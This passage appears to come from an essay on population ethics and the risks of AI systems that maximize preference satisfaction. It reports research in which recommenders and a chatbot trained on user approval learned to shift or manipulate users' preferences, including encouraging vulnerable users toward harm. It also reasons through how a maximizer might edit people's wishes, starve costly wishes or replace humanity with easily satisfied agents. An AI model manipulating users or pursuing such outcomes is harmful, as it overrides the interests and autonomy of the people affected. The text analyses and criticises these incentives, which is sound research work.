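| World | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 | Number-dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people with 20 satisfied preferences each | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 952 |
| 5,000 minimal agents | 5,000 | 1 | −45,000 | 833 |
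| 5 agents with 1,000 trivial wishes each | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 4,975 |
| 1 agent with 5,000 trivial wishes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,990 | 4,995 |

People score higher than minimal agents on every view except the total view. But a world containing one agent with 5,000 trivial wishes scores at least as high as any other world in the table on all four views. Multiplying by D wouldn't discourage this, because D doesn't depend on how many agents hold the preferences.

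### Why no ranking satisfies everyone

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that trouble of this kind is unavoidable. As Eckersley summarizes the theorem, any complete ranking of populations by welfare has at least one of these consequences:

- For any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.
- Adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with positive welfare.
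- An unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with a higher total and average.
- A population can be better than another of the same size in which every person is happier.
- It can be bad to add a group of people, yet better to add a larger group who are worse off.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for lowering one person from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare.

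The total view has the first consequence, and the average view has the second. Such proofs work by finding a series of worlds that each seem better than, or at least as good as, the one before, and that lead back to the start. Eckersley reports a simpler theorem by Arrhenius that shows the pattern. The steps are easiest to follow with made-up numbers:

1. In world A, 100 people have a welfare of 100.
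2. In world B, those 100 people have 101, and there are another 9,900 people with a welfare of 1. Everyone from A has gained and the newcomers have positive welfare, so B is not worse than A.
3. In world C, 10,000 people all have a welfare of 2. The total is the same as in B and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so C is at least as good as B.
4. In world D, the same number of people all have a welfare of 3, so D is better than C.

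It follows that D is better than A. But anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion thinks that some population as happy as A's is at least as good as any population with lives as poor as D's. Making A larger doesn't resolve the conflict, because the AI can make the other worlds larger too.

Eckersley concludes that a powerful AI should not have a single fixed ranking of outcomes. An objective function gives each world a number, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle, so any such function must violate one of these intuitions. Learning the function from human judgments doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because a rate that suits today's population could let the total far outweigh the average once technology allowed a much larger population. The weighted sum of N and D failed in the same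 way. Because people disagree so much about which intuition to sacrifice, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine.

The alternative is an uncertain objective, which could leave some pairs of worlds unranked or assign a probability to one being better than the other. Eckersley proves that leaving a single pair unranked is not enough to break a circle, because the remaining comparisons would still imply a ranking for that pair. If the objective uses probabilities, at least one comparison in a circle of k must have at least a 1/k probability of being wrong. In the example with four worlds, the AI can therefore be at most 75% confident in at least one of the four comparisons.

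Eckersley acknowledges that the hard part is deciding how such an AI should act. If it had exactly 75% confidence in each comparison and always moved to the world that was probably better, it would go from A to B, C and D and then back to A. If it considered all four worlds at once, each would have a 25% chance of being the best. Eckersley suggests one rule under which the AI acts only when the leading option is ahead by some margin and otherwise asks for supervision. Here all four are tied, so it would have to ask. The rule works only if the AI considers the whole circle at once instead of facing the choices one at a time.

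Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while those that are uncertain will try to disempower only agents that threaten a wide range of objectives. This is plausible, since an agent that might be wrong has a reason to keep its critics around, but Eckersley doesn't prove it.

### Accepting the conclusion

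Some philosophers respond to the impossibility results by accepting the repugnant conclusion. The total view satisfies the other conditions in Arrhenius's theorems, so its defenders have to give up only the intuition that the conclusion is unacceptable. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that this intuition is among the best candidates for revision, because several factors may distort it. People are bad at imagining very large numbers and at seeing how small goods add up. They may picture themselves in one of the populations and prefer the comfortable one. They may also think of a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is a good one.

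Parfit (2016) was not persuaded by the point about large numbers. He replied that even if we can't imagine such numbers adequately, we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones.

Huemer's defence supports the total view more than it supports maximizing satisfied preferences, because it assumes that each life in the huge population is good for the person living it. That assumption is doubtful for minimal agents. Someone could accept that a trillion modest human lives are better than a billion splendid ones and still see no value in a trillion minimal agents with their lamps lit.

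### Giving up a different condition

Other philosophers try to weaken one of the theorems' conditions. In *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), Thomas argues that many of the theorems resemble the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, if welfare falls in many small steps, each offset by adding more people, there may be no clear point at which the world stops getting better, and it may be indeterminate which of two nearby worlds is better. Thomas is cautious about this approach because the toy models he built to show that it is consistent don't seem very promising in themselves.

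Critical-range views replace the single critical level with a range. Adding a life within that range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor equally good. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. However, *Population Ethics* notes that such a view can't rank the excellent world above the huge one and instead treats them as incomparable. The view would therefore neither require a maximizer to build the huge population nor forbid it.

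Late in his life, Parfit tried a stricter solution, holding that many people with a high quality of life are better than any number of people whose lives are much less good, although extra lives of the second kind never lose their value. Thomas objects that this breaks down under uncertainty, which is a serious problem for an AI because it almost always chooses between gambles. Suppose world A contains many excellent lives and world Z contains lives barely worth living. One option is a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of A, and otherwise Z. The other is the certainty of a world like Z but ten times larger. If the chance of A is small enough, the certainty seems better. But then A's advantage over Z can be only some finite multiple of the larger world's advantage over Z. If extra lives never lose their value, adding enough of them will make up the difference, and the repugnant conclusion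 returns.

Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, treats everyone alike, favours equality and always counts a gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses. Its simplest form adds two terms. One rises with total welfare but has an upper limit, so population size alone can't outweigh everything else. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative.

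Suppose the first term is 10x/(x + 10) when total welfare x is positive. A trillion people with a welfare of 50 each score about 10 + 50 = 60. If one person with a welfare of 0 joins them, the geometric mean drops to zero and the score falls to 10, below the 17.9 that two people with a welfare of 11 each would score. Sakamoto admits that letting one person ruin a "galactic utopia" like this is unacceptable. An AI following the rule would put great effort into preventing anyone with zero welfare from ever existing. It could also raise the geometric mean without limit by creating a single agent with an enormous number of trivial wishes.

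Sakamoto then shows that slightly stronger versions of the two requirements clash again. One stronger version rules out any low level of welfare at which a large enough population would beat every other, however happy. The other requires that adding a better group is never worse than adding a worse group. No rule can satisfy both if it is also continuous, favours equality, counts every individual gain and has at least one case where adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as before. (The Saturation View tries to escape by giving value to variety itself.)

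### Denying that there is anything to avoid

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement in *Utilitas* (Zuber et al.). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not agree that the conclusion is true. Some accept it, while others think the idea of a life barely worth living is too unclear for the question to make sense.

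When Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced the statement on a discussion forum, one commenter said it contained little argument and had a "whiff of an appeal to authority". Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics. The commenter is right that a list of signatures doesn't refute an intuition, but the statement also summarizes several arguments for its claims.

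One of these arguments is practical. The repugnant conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, which may never be possible, so theories that accept it may agree with theories that reject it in every real decision. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears explore this response in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* It is reasonable for climate policy, where nobody can choose to create trillions of people at once, but much weaker for an AI that can manufacture agents, because the AI could choose to create a huge population.

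### What cheap copying changes

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes why digital minds, which run as software and have interests that matter, would make such populations feasible. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. An owner could also delete an outdated mind and replace it at once with a fully formed new one, which might lead to enormous numbers of very short lives.

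Each mind would probably also need fewer resources than a human. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, which would multiply the difference again if subjective time is what counts. Shulman and Bostrom add that designers could give such minds wishes trivially easy to satisfy.

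Whether a maximizer would make many small minds or a few huge ones depends on how welfare grows with a mind's size. If doubling the resources used for a mind less than doubles its welfare, the total is greatest with as many tiny minds as possible, and if it more than doubles its welfare, with a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human-sized minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources only by a suspicious coincidence. In the toy world, 5,000 minimal agents and one agent with 5,000 wishes were equally good on the total view only because every wish took the same resources.

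*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that a single digital mind could benefit from resources more than any human with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by sheer number. The distinction doesn't matter on the total view, but it does on the others. With a critical level of 10, a billion copies of a minimal agent score −9 billion, while a single mind with a billion satisfied wishes scores almost a billion.

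A designer might try to keep copies from raising the score. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, societies might require them to share their voting power with their copies. An objective could likewise give a million copies of an agent the combined weight of one. But the AI could then make each copy slightly different, which is the problem of trivial variants applied to agents instead of preferences. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

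If digital minds had the same claim to a basic income as humans, and could multiply quickly, an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom propose that humans and digital minds could still both do well. If 99.99% of resources went to the most efficient digital minds and 0.01% to humans, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. It might also be over 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% of resources enormous wealth.

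They recommend this division as a compromise between moral views and as a hedge against moral error. An AI that maximized only the total would reject it, because it would gain another 0.01% by taking the humans' share. Humans would keep their share only if some institution could enforce the arrangement indefinitely against far more numerous and capable minds, or if the AI's objective allowed for the possibility that the total view is wrong.

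## Favouring preferences that are easy to satisfy

Human preferences take more resources to satisfy than those of a minimal agent. An AI with fixed resources can satisfy the most preferences by starting with those that need the least and working upward until the resources run out. It can leave the remaining, more demanding preferences unsatisfied, replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy, or get rid of the people who have them.

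### Costly wishes among existing people

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources for a village with 121 unmet wishes. A hundred are small, such as a sharpened knife or a mended gate, and take 5 units each. Twenty villagers want a new roof, which takes 50 units, and one wants a kidney transplant, which takes 500. The AI uses 500 units on the hundred small wishes and the other 500 on ten roofs, satisfying 110 preferences. If it provided the transplant instead of the roofs, it would satisfy only 101.

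Ambitious people do badly too. A villager who wants twenty small things gets all of them, while one who has spent thirty years planning an observatory gets nothing. Waser's partial credit for progress towards a goal doesn't help her, because half an observatory takes half the resources and counts as half a satisfied preference, which is the same return as building the whole thing.

With 2,000 units, the AI could satisfy all 121 wishes if the list stayed the same. But if it can also make minimal agents at 2 units each, no budget is large enough for it to get to the villagers' wishes.

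Weighting wishes by strength helps somewhat. The AI would then rank them by strength per unit of cost, so the transplant would come before the roofs if the patient wanted it more than ten times as much as the others wanted roofs. That seems likely for a wish to stay alive, but less likely for a wish for an observatory.

### Changing the wish instead of the world

Now suppose the AI can use 20 units to replace any wish with one that is already satisfied. That is fewer units than a roof or a transplant needs, so the AI edits all 21 of the large wishes for 420 units and grants the hundred small ones for 500. All 121 preferences are now satisfied, with 80 units left over. The patient is still dying, but now wants the illness to run its course. When the AI can edit wishes, it never has to spend more than 20 units to satisfy a preference.

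In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke distinguishes two directions of fit, changing the world to fit a preference and changing the preference to fit the world. If Ben is starving, for example, one can give him food or make him want to die. Preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that maximizes overall preference satisfaction, is neutral between the two. It does not require feeding Ben, although people usually read it as if it did.

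Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that takes the second method to its limit. It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then creates the strongest possible preference for everything that is true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. If everyone were connected to the machine, total satisfaction would be as high as possible without creating more people.

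A wish not to have one's wants altered also offers little protection. As Zinke points out, the machine can change this second-order preference before it changes the first-order one. If there are preferences about that preference too, the machine starts with the highest-order one and works down, so no change violates a wish that anyone still has. The exception is a wish that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. The machine can't remove that wish without frustrating it, but satisfying all the other preferences could easily outweigh that one frustration.

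### Rawls, Arneson and the pill

The political philosopher John Rawls made a related charge in 1982. He argued that if overall satisfaction is all that matters, people must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and even to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction, which would make them what he called bare persons.

Richard Arneson gave a concrete example of the charge in 2006. He imagined being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone then offers him a pill that would erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, the pill makes him want to read about science instead, so that nobody can object merely because the new life seems low. The essay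 also assumes that he is not deceived and that his gains outweigh the frustration of his old desires.

A defender of the pill can say that Arneson is neglecting his future self, like a young man who won't save for old age. The essay answers that the two cases differ. The young man will grow old whatever he does, so he will have the wishes he is neglecting. But the wishes that favour the pill will exist only if Arneson takes it, so he lets nobody down by refusing.

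Another defence is that the two lives are too different to compare. This avoids the conclusion that Arneson should take the pill, but it gives nobody a reason to protect him from it. On this view, Arneson wrote, if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad, for the friend's sake", but most people would surely be sad.

Arneson had himself earlier argued that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that even these idealized preferences don't settle what to do when preferences change. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, but only by acquiring a banker's values. On a scale where the best life he can imagine scores 1 and the worst 0, Paul the artist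 rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3, but if he became a banker he would rate the banker's life at 1.

If an AI scores each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, the artist's life gets 0.8 and the banker's gets 1, so the AI makes him a banker. This ignores Paul's present interest in what he becomes. If the AI instead scores both lives by his present values, it keeps him an artist, but if he did become a banker, it would go on judging his life by values he had given up. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure based on preference satisfaction has one of these two defects, and prefers a list of goods that people with different values can all recognize.

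He also considers someone who ranks their own possible preferences only by how easy they are to satisfy. Such a person could not be committed to a cause or a friend, because commitment includes wanting to keep caring when it becomes hard. A maximizer that can edit preferences ranks everyone's possible preferences this way.

### When a change seems right

A ban on changing preferences would go too far. Zinke describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. Her parents do nothing wrong by encouraging her interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and don't want to go separately, so a friend who persuades one of them to change their mind has helped them both.

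These cases suggest a rule of satisfying the preferences people actually have, and changing them only when satisfying them is impossible. Zinke calls this a Preference Principle, but doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The reasons for satisfying existing preferences first seem to involve autonomy, or shaping one's own wants, and a theory that values only satisfaction can't include such reasons.

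The rule would also restrain an AI less than it seems. Ann and Ben's preferences conflict only because money is short, and by that standard the village's 121 wishes also conflict, since 1,000 units can't satisfy them all. An AI following the rule could grant the wishes that need the fewest units and then declare the transplant impossible. The honeymoon case is probably acceptable because a friend gives reasons that Ann can reject, and because Ann already wants a holiday with Ben more than she wants mountains.

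In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. He distinguished this process, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar concern about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little, so a measure of fulfilled desires can make them look well off.

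Zinke mentions the difference between deliberate and unconscious adaptation as another possible basis for a Preference Principle. It would permit Ann to talk herself out of wanting stardom but disqualify the fox's unconscious change of heart. Adaptive preferences also show that an AI could change what people want without a pill or a machine. It could leave the transplants and observatories unfunded for a generation and let the villagers stop hoping for them. A bare count would deduct nothing for the years of frustration, and the smaller wishes that follow would be easy to satisfy.

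### What recommenders and chatbots do to preferences

Researchers first examined this incentive in systems that recommend videos, posts and products. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because they are stronger and so produce more engagement. A system that maximizes long-term engagement therefore gains by moving users towards those tastes.

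They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the whole group's preferences to nearly the same point, and one that considered only the next click did so less. As a baseline, they estimated how preferences would have drifted under random recommendations. Against that baseline, the reinforcement learning system was 35% worse than the next-click system, which was 40% worse than a system they had penalized for shifting preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar baseline for limiting how far and how fast a system may shift what someone wants. The simulation demonstrates the incentive but can't show how strongly real people would respond, because the users' behaviour came from a model.

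*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with one user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates his first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences to serve. Each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

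Chatbots trained on user approval can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later if they tried and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks and nudge these users to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

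In simulated therapy conversations, the result was more worrying. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A maximizer that could tell whose preferences are easy to change would have the same incentive to start with those people.

Since 2025, several large trials have measured such shifts in real people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

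At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. After a month, the relationship-seeking AI had produced no measurable benefit to participants' emotional or social health.

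A growing desire to talk to a chatbot is a mild version of the addiction in Parfit's drug example. It is very easy to satisfy because the chatbot is always available, and a count of satisfied preferences would rise whether or not anyone enjoyed the conversations.

In another trial, people's preferences moved away from other humans. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for 28 days about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

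| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The impersonal group hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from the personal content rather than from a month of using ChatGPT. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked 944 people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect appeared even among people who had first chosen a human.

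These are stated preferences, and nobody yet knows whether the participants went on to see less of their friends. But patient human listeners are scarcer than chatbots, so an AI that favours easily satisfied preferences would score higher with every person who made this switch.

Some shifts outlast the system that caused them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment with 4,965 American users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved users' policy priorities and views of current events in a conservative direction, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Turning it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, partly because users had started following accounts the algorithm showed them and kept following them afterwards. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting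 changes in human moral values* (2026) similarly found that short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and that the effect was larger two weeks later.

These trials show that people's wants can change, but none shows a deployed system changing them to make them easier to satisfy. Systems may, however, get higher approval ratings for changing what people want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect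 a robust human desire to defer. If so, an AI that took over people's moral decisions would be meeting an easily satisfied preference.

### Replacing the people

If editing people takes more resources than replacing them, the AI has a reason to replace them. The forum post *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* concludes that an AI programmed with preference utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy. The full argument has five premises.

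1. The AI ranks worlds by how much preference satisfaction they contain, regardless of whose it is.
2. Technology will make it possible to create creatures with almost any wants.
3. Some of these creatures would get more satisfaction than humans out of the same resources.
4. Humans use resources that the creatures could use.
5. The satisfaction gained from the creatures would exceed everything lost by killing the humans.

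The first premise describes the objective, and the second is a forecast. The third could be false on some measures of satisfaction, since a human life contains much that a simple creature's life lacks. But it is hard to deny if satisfied preferences are simply counted, because a preference for a lit lamp then counts as much as a preference for finishing a novel. The fourth would be false only if resources were unlimited.

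The usual reply is to dispute the fifth premise, because people very much want not to be killed, and killing them would frustrate that wish along with most of their others. To test this reply, suppose a person has 100 preferences, 60 of them satisfied at 10 units each. The same 600 units would support 300 minimal agents. Suppose also that the AI subtracts frustrated preferences from satisfied ones and counts all 100 of a dead person's preferences as frustrated, which is the assumption most favourable to the reply. The living person scores 60 − 40 = 20, while killing and replacing them scores 300 − 100 = 200.

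In this count, the wish not to be killed is one preference in a hundred. Suppose instead that it has a strength of s, while every other preference has a strength of 1. The living person then scores s + 59 − 40 and replacement scores 300 − 99 − s, so sparing the person is better if s is more than 91. A wish to live may well be more than 91 times as strong as a wish for a lit lamp, so the reply succeeds when minimal agents require this many resources. The table shows what happens as they require fewer.

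| Cost of a minimal agent | Agents that 600 units support | Strength above which the person survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 300 | 91 |
| 0.2 units | 3,000 | 1,441 |
| 0.002 units | 300,000 | 149,941 |

However strong people's wish to live is, if its strength is finite, it will be outweighed once the AI can create new agents with few enough resources. The AI can also avoid frustrating that wish at all. It could remove the wish before killing people, in the order Zinke describes. Or it could persuade people to have no more children and wait. Nobody would be killed, and the children who were never born would have no wishes to frustrate.

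The post's author later drew a distinction that the objective lacks. Given a choice between creating a person who would have 95 units of welfare and one who would have 100, the author would create the second. But if the first person already existed, the author would oppose killing them to make room for the second. Most people would agree, but an AI that only adds up satisfaction can't treat the two cases differently unless the killing itself lowers the total. (Rules that count only prior preferences try to build this distinction in.)

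### Utility monsters

People's strong wish to live protects them only as long as minimal agents have weak wishes. An AI that maximizes the total strength of satisfied preferences favours those with the most strength per unit of resources, and it can raise that ratio by creating preferences that are stronger or that need fewer resources. Suppose a typical human wish has a strength of 10 and takes 10 units of resources to satisfy, a ratio of 1. A minimal agent's wish has a strength of 1 and takes 2 units, a ratio of 0.5, so the AI would put people first. But an artificial mind whose wishes have a strength of 1,000 and take 100 units each has a ratio of 10, and the AI would give it all the resources.

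The utility monster in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require everybody to sacrifice themselves to it. A human utility monster is implausible because people have broadly similar brains and a tenth meal does less for anyone than the first. Designers of digital minds need not respect either limit. Shulman and Bostrom call minds with such claims on others super-beneficiaries, and treat stronger preferences as one of several ways to produce them.

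The monster need not enjoy anything or resemble a person. The blogger niplav (2023) supposes that parents could select embryos for a strong preference for having been born. If the preferences of possible people count, preference utilitarianism seems to require creating as many such children as possible, even though they might not be happy. Under stronger optimization, niplav expects the being that most prefers to exist to look nothing like a human, and suggests "an intricate e-coli-sized web of diamond". A powerful search is not limited to improved versions of familiar things, which is how people tend to picture the best outcome under a formula.

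Giving every agent the same total weight prevents a utility monster from dominating, but it restores the advantage of creating many minimal agents. Capping the strength of preferences has the same effect, because preferences at the cap differ only in the resources needed to satisfy them.

### Weighting by complexity

Another option is to give extra weight to creatures with complex, humanlike values. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* rejects this because the AI still replaces people with simpler creatures if the weight is too small, and minor human pleasures justify serious harm to animals if it is large.

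A weight large enough to put human preferences ahead of minimal agents' preferences may be too large to apply to animals. If satisfying a human preference takes 10 units of resources and satisfying a minimal agent's takes 2, human preferences need a weight above 5 to come first. If the agent's preference takes only 0.002 units, human preferences need a weight above 5,000. Applied to all simple creatures, that weight would allow one person's wish for a slightly warmer porch to override the wishes of 5,000 animals.

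A commenter on the post thought the right weights could solve the problem. If a one-gram paperclip is worth 1 and a one-tonne steel sculpture is worth a billion, anyone with a tonne of iron will make the sculpture, because a tonne of paperclips is worth only a million. Another replied that this works only if one chooses the weights to get the desired answer. Simple creatures might also use resources that humans don't compete for, such as silicon, and then making them would not mean giving up any sculptures.

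The post's own solution is a ranking in which a smaller population with humane values can be better than a larger and happier population of animals. To prevent this from justifying unlimited animal suffering, the author adds that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with positive total welfare. A critic objected that whether an act is allowed can then depend on animals that nobody's choice affects. Suppose that creating one happy human would cause 50 units of animal suffering. The rule permits this if other animals have 100 units of happiness, even if they live in another cluster of galaxies, but forbids it if there are no other animals.

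An AI can also manufacture complexity. A designer would have to measure complexity somehow, perhaps by how many different wants a creature has and how they depend on each other. The AI could then create beings with elaborate wants that are all easy to satisfy or already satisfied. These beings would count as complex by that measure, but satisfying them would still take fewer resources than satisfying people.

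### How far diversity protects humans

Counting diversity helps prevent the neglect of preferences that are hard to satisfy. Under the square-root score, each further preference of a kind adds less than the one before, so it is worth satisfying at least a few of the hard ones. If there are plenty of preferences of every kind, the best allocation satisfies a number of each kind proportional to 1/c², where c is the amount of resources needed to satisfy one preference of that kind.

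If one kind of wish costs ten times as much as another, it therefore gets a tenth of the resources, and the AI satisfies a hundredth as many wishes of that kind. If a transplant costs 100 times as much as mending a gate, the AI would provide one transplant for every 10,000 gates it mends. This is better than providing none, but it is still severe rationing by price.

The protection against replacement is weaker, because D doesn't depend on who has the preferences. An AI could study the 100 kinds of human preference and create digital agents with versions of them that take fewer resources to satisfy. For example, an agent might want a simulated garden instead of the real one a villager wants.

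The budget of 10,000 units satisfied 1,000 human preferences. At 2 units each, it would satisfy 5,000 of the digital agents' preferences, or 50 of each kind. If the simulated garden and the real one count as the same kind, D is 100 in both cases, so N × D is 500,000 for the digital agents and 100,000 for people.

A designer could try to prevent this by treating each kind of human preference and its digital version as wholly different, so that human preferences add diversity nothing else can supply. With the square-root score, the best mixture gives people a sixth of the budget and satisfies 167 human preferences instead of 1,000. With N × D at q = 2, the best mixture gives them nothing, because each human preference uses as much of the budget as five digital ones and the added diversity doesn't make up for that.

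## The Saturation View: variety as a value with a ceiling

A product of N and D, or a sum of square roots, is a makeshift way to reward amount and variety together. The philosopher William MacAskill developed a more exact one with Christian Tarsney and published it in April 2026 as *The Saturation View*, a draft for the research organisation Forethought. On this view, the value of a world depends on how much welfare it contains and how widely that welfare is spread across different kinds of life or experience. No single kind can add more than a fixed amount of value, however often it occurs.

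MacAskill describes the draft as a first attempt and expects it to contain errors. About two weeks later, he replied to critics' comments and said that he and Tarsney were working on an academic paper. He sees fairly strong arguments for the total view, but considers the new theory the most plausible alternative he knows of. He doesn't claim that anyone should believe it outright.

### Variety and Homogeneity

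MacAskill begins with two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better. But Homogeneity has the higher total, the higher average and the more equal distribution, so it ranks higher on nearly every population axiology.

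Two principles that most theories accept are enough to produce this ranking. Pareto holds that if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that world is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. With three people and made-up numbers, the proof runs as follows:

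1. Variety contains a cellist with a welfare of 8, a sailor with 9 and an astronomer with 10.
2. Raise the cellist and the sailor to 10 and leave their lives otherwise as they were. By Pareto, this world is better than Variety.
3. Homogeneity contains three copies of the astronomer, all with 10. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the world in which all three different people have 10.

Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. Under Anonymity, the differences between the lives don't count, so anyone who values variety has to reject it. They also have to reject Pareto, at least in its general form, because the same three people might exist in both worlds, with the cellist and the sailor remade as copies of the astronomer. Nobody would be worse off, yet the variety would be gone. MacAskill keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

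Nobody has faced a choice between variety and uniformity alone, because attempts to impose uniformity on people usually make them worse off as well. Software minds that anyone can copy exactly would change that. Under a rule based only on welfare levels, the best use of fixed resources would then be to make as many copies as possible of the most efficient kind of mind. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem, and a universe full of minimal agents with their lamps lit is an instance of it.

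### Is variety valuable for its own sake?

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks what we would hope to find on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody on Earth will ever see. He expects most people to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and forests to microbes, and beings who disagree about art and ethics to beings who all think alike. He admits that this is a vivid statement of the intuition that diversity has intrinsic value, not an argument for it.

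The intuition that variety has value goes back to Plato. He, Plotinus and Leibniz held versions of the principle of plenitude, on which a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life instead of only the best one. Thomas Aquinas remarked that an angel is better than a stone, but that two angels aren't therefore better than an angel and a stone. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2022) quotes him and adds a thought experiment in which the universe is about to end and humanity can save three objects in a capsule that nobody will ever open. The objects come in three unknown types, and Baum and Owe would save one of each. They also conclude that diversity may be a weak value compared with others, which would support using it as a tie-breaker more than making it half of an AI's objective.

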